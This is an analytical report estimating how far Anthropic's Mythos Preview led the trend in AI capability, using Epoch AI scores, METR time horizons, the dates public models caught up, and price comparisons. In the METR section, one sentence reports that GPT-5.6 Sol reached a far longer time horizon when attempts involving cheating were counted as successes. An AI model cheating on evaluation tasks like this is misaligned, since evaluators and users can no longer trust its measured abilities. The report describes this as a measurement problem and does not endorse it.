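Epoch AI's public index is more useful for comparing Mythos Preview with other companies' models than Anthropic's faster pace, which doesn't show that Mythos Preview was far ahead of them. On the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, up from 6 points a year for earlier types of model. One point is therefore a little less than a month of progress.

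The table shows Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column converts each model's distance from the trend line on its release date into months.

| Model | Release date | Score | 90% interval | Position relative to trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 3.3 months behind |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 1.2 months behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 1.3 months ahead |
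| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.4 months ahead |

Epoch AI lists no score for Mythos Preview. In May, Point Estimate estimated one in three ways, using Epoch AI's published code and Anthropic's published results:

| Method | Estimated score | Months ahead of trend | Range in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, plus a few other tests | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
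| Conversion of Anthropic's own index score | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

SWE-bench Pro affects the 161.5 estimate more than any other benchmark does. Removing it lowers the estimate by 0.9 points, or a little over three weeks of progress. Mythos Preview would still be more than a month ahead, so its overall lead doesn't depend entirely on a test whose answers it may have partly memorised.

Point Estimate also compared Mythos Preview's scores on individual benchmarks with the trend for each. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 1.6 months ahead with them. It was on trend on OSWorld and ten months ahead on the flawed SWE-bench Verified, where scores had barely moved for almost a year.

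Epoch AI's September scores are not directly comparable with these estimates, because the scale shifts as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart*, 160 in June, according to ProPakistani, and 161.7 in September, while Opus 4.6 stayed at about 155. Mythos Preview's score would probably have risen along with GPT-5.5 Pro's. On the April scale, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 Pro by 1.4 to 2.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either score.

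Fable 5's score of 162.5 on the September scale is a rough upper limit for Mythos Preview, which was probably no better overall than its upgrade. At that score, Mythos Preview would have been 2.5 months ahead of trend on 7 April. Mythos Preview's lead could have been larger, because Fable 5's added safeguards may have lowered that model's score, but 2.5 months fits Point Estimate's figures.

### Why the two estimates differ

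Point Estimate used Anthropic's chart to put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the company's own trend. When it converted the same score to Epoch AI's scale, the lead over the trend for all developers was only 1.6 months. The estimates differ mainly because they use different trends.

Earlier Claude models were behind the trend on Epoch AI's scale. Opus 4.5 was nearly four months behind in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was nearly two months behind in February 2026. Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead in April, which was a large improvement for Anthropic, but much of that improvement was catching up. Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2024.

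Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 165 to 168 on the September scale to be five to seven months ahead of all developers. No model on Epoch AI's list had reached 163 by then.

METR later found a similar difference between the two kinds of trend. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. Earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The second explanation would mean that public benchmarks understate Mythos Preview's lead.

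Mythos Preview's overall lead is also much smaller than the seven-month lead Epoch AI estimated in cybersecurity, where the tests mostly measure skill at building attacks.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects to all such measurements of a model's lead. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a point on a capability scale always represents the same amount of improvement. Converting points to months avoids part of the problem, because a month is a fixed unit of time. But if a model is ahead of all the others, the conversion still assumes that the trend line will continue straight. The time other models took to match Mythos Preview's scores is a more solid measure, but it is only available afterwards.

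### What length of task could it complete?

METR measures the length of task a model can complete, as the AI Security Institute does, but its tasks cover software work in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR hires skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take.
2. A model makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
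4. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

For example, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier and about four hours to train an image model to resist deliberate attempts to fool it. When an AI model succeeds at a task, it usually finishes much faster.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228, and just five take 16 hours or more.

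METR lists both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says this was still true in October. The best available comparison is Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is about 12 hours.

According to Metavert, time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, 12 hours in early February would have grown to nearly 17 hours by 7 April, so a result of "at least 16" doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. A true figure of 55 hours would put the model about seven months ahead of the pace set by Opus 4.6, while 8.5 hours would make it worse than Opus 4.6.

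Two later evaluations were also limited by METR's tasks. eWeek (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks. It generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but considered the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement".

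### When did public models catch up?

The table shows the first public model known to have matched or nearly matched each Mythos Preview score. The OSWorld-Verified figures are from Anthropic's corrected test setup.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview (%) | Public model | Score (%) | Days after 7 April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0 | GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 16 |
| BrowseComp | 86.9 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1 | 16 |
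| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | Fable 5 | 80.0 | 63 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | Fable 5 | 64.5 | 63 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.4 | Fable 5 | 85.0 | 63 |

Fable 5 fell just short on the last two tests, by margins small enough that chance could easily explain them. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, later public models such as Opus 5.5 were clearly ahead of Mythos Preview.

On SWE-bench Pro, the public models improved slowly and then jumped. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% in April and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on 28 May, still 8.6 points below Mythos Preview. Twelve days later, Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

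That jump came when Anthropic released an upgraded Mythos model to the public. The two-month gap therefore mostly reflects how long Anthropic kept this line of models restricted, not how long a competitor would have needed to reach 77.8%, which could have been longer. OpenAI's own models did catch up on command-line work and web search.

### Which date should count?

Estimates of how many months ahead Mythos Preview was depend on the date assigned to it. Point Estimate used 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card, but dated the other models from general availability. It points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Developers often announce impressive results long before releasing a model, as OpenAI did with o3, and often give selected companies access weeks early.

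GPT-5.5 also went to selected users first. OpenAI says nearly 200 partners tried it before release, compared with about 50 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview. Dating GPT-5.5 from the day those partners got it would make it look further ahead of trend, but OpenAI's launch post doesn't give that date.

Anthropic does give an earlier date for its own model. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Each choice of date leads to a different answer:

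- With the internal date, Mythos Preview was about two and a half to three and a half months ahead of trend, if that early version was as good as the final one.
- With the announcement date, it was one to two months ahead.
- With the date when the public got Fable 5, a model with Mythos Preview's score would have been on trend or up to a month behind.

The announcement date is the most reasonable one for judging how advanced Anthropic's technology was, because by then partners were using Mythos Preview and its scores were public. But using that date slightly overstates the model's lead, since OpenAI and Google presumably were also testing better models than the ones they were selling. For someone who wanted to know what they could use, only the public release date mattered, and Mythos Preview itself was never publicly released.

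### Was it worth the price?

Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7 and four to five times as much as GPT-5.5. Its value for money depends on how many tokens it used and how much an extra correct answer was worth.

Suppose Opus 4.7 costs $1 per problem on SWE-bench Pro and Mythos Preview uses the same number of tokens. For 100 problems, Opus 4.7 would cost $100 and solve about 64, while Mythos Preview would cost $500 and solve about 78. Each additional solution would cost about $30. That could be cheap for a company repairing critical software but expensive for one fixing minor bugs.

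If Mythos Preview needed only a fifth as many tokens as Opus 4.7, it would cost the same and solve more problems. On BrowseComp, it cost about as much as Opus 4.6, but it may save fewer tokens on other kinds of tasks.

Token prices can be a misleading guide to what a model costs to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost of running its Intelligence Index, a set of ten benchmarks, on the two public models. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort cost 30% less than Opus 4.7 at max, although OpenAI charges more per output token. GPT-5.5 also scored 3 points higher, so it was better value on those tests. No comparable measurement exists for Mythos Preview.

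On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at a much lower token price, so there was little reason to pay more for that kind of work. GPT-5.5 Pro was closer in price, costing 20% more than Mythos Preview for input tokens and 44% more for output tokens. The two models were about equally good on Epoch AI's scale, as far as the estimates can show.

GPT-5.5 Pro's tokens cost six times as much as the standard GPT-5.5's, but it scored only 3 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a gain that normally takes about two and a half months. Customers who could wait that long would probably have got the same improvement for much less. In June, Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, and its tokens cost two-fifths as much.
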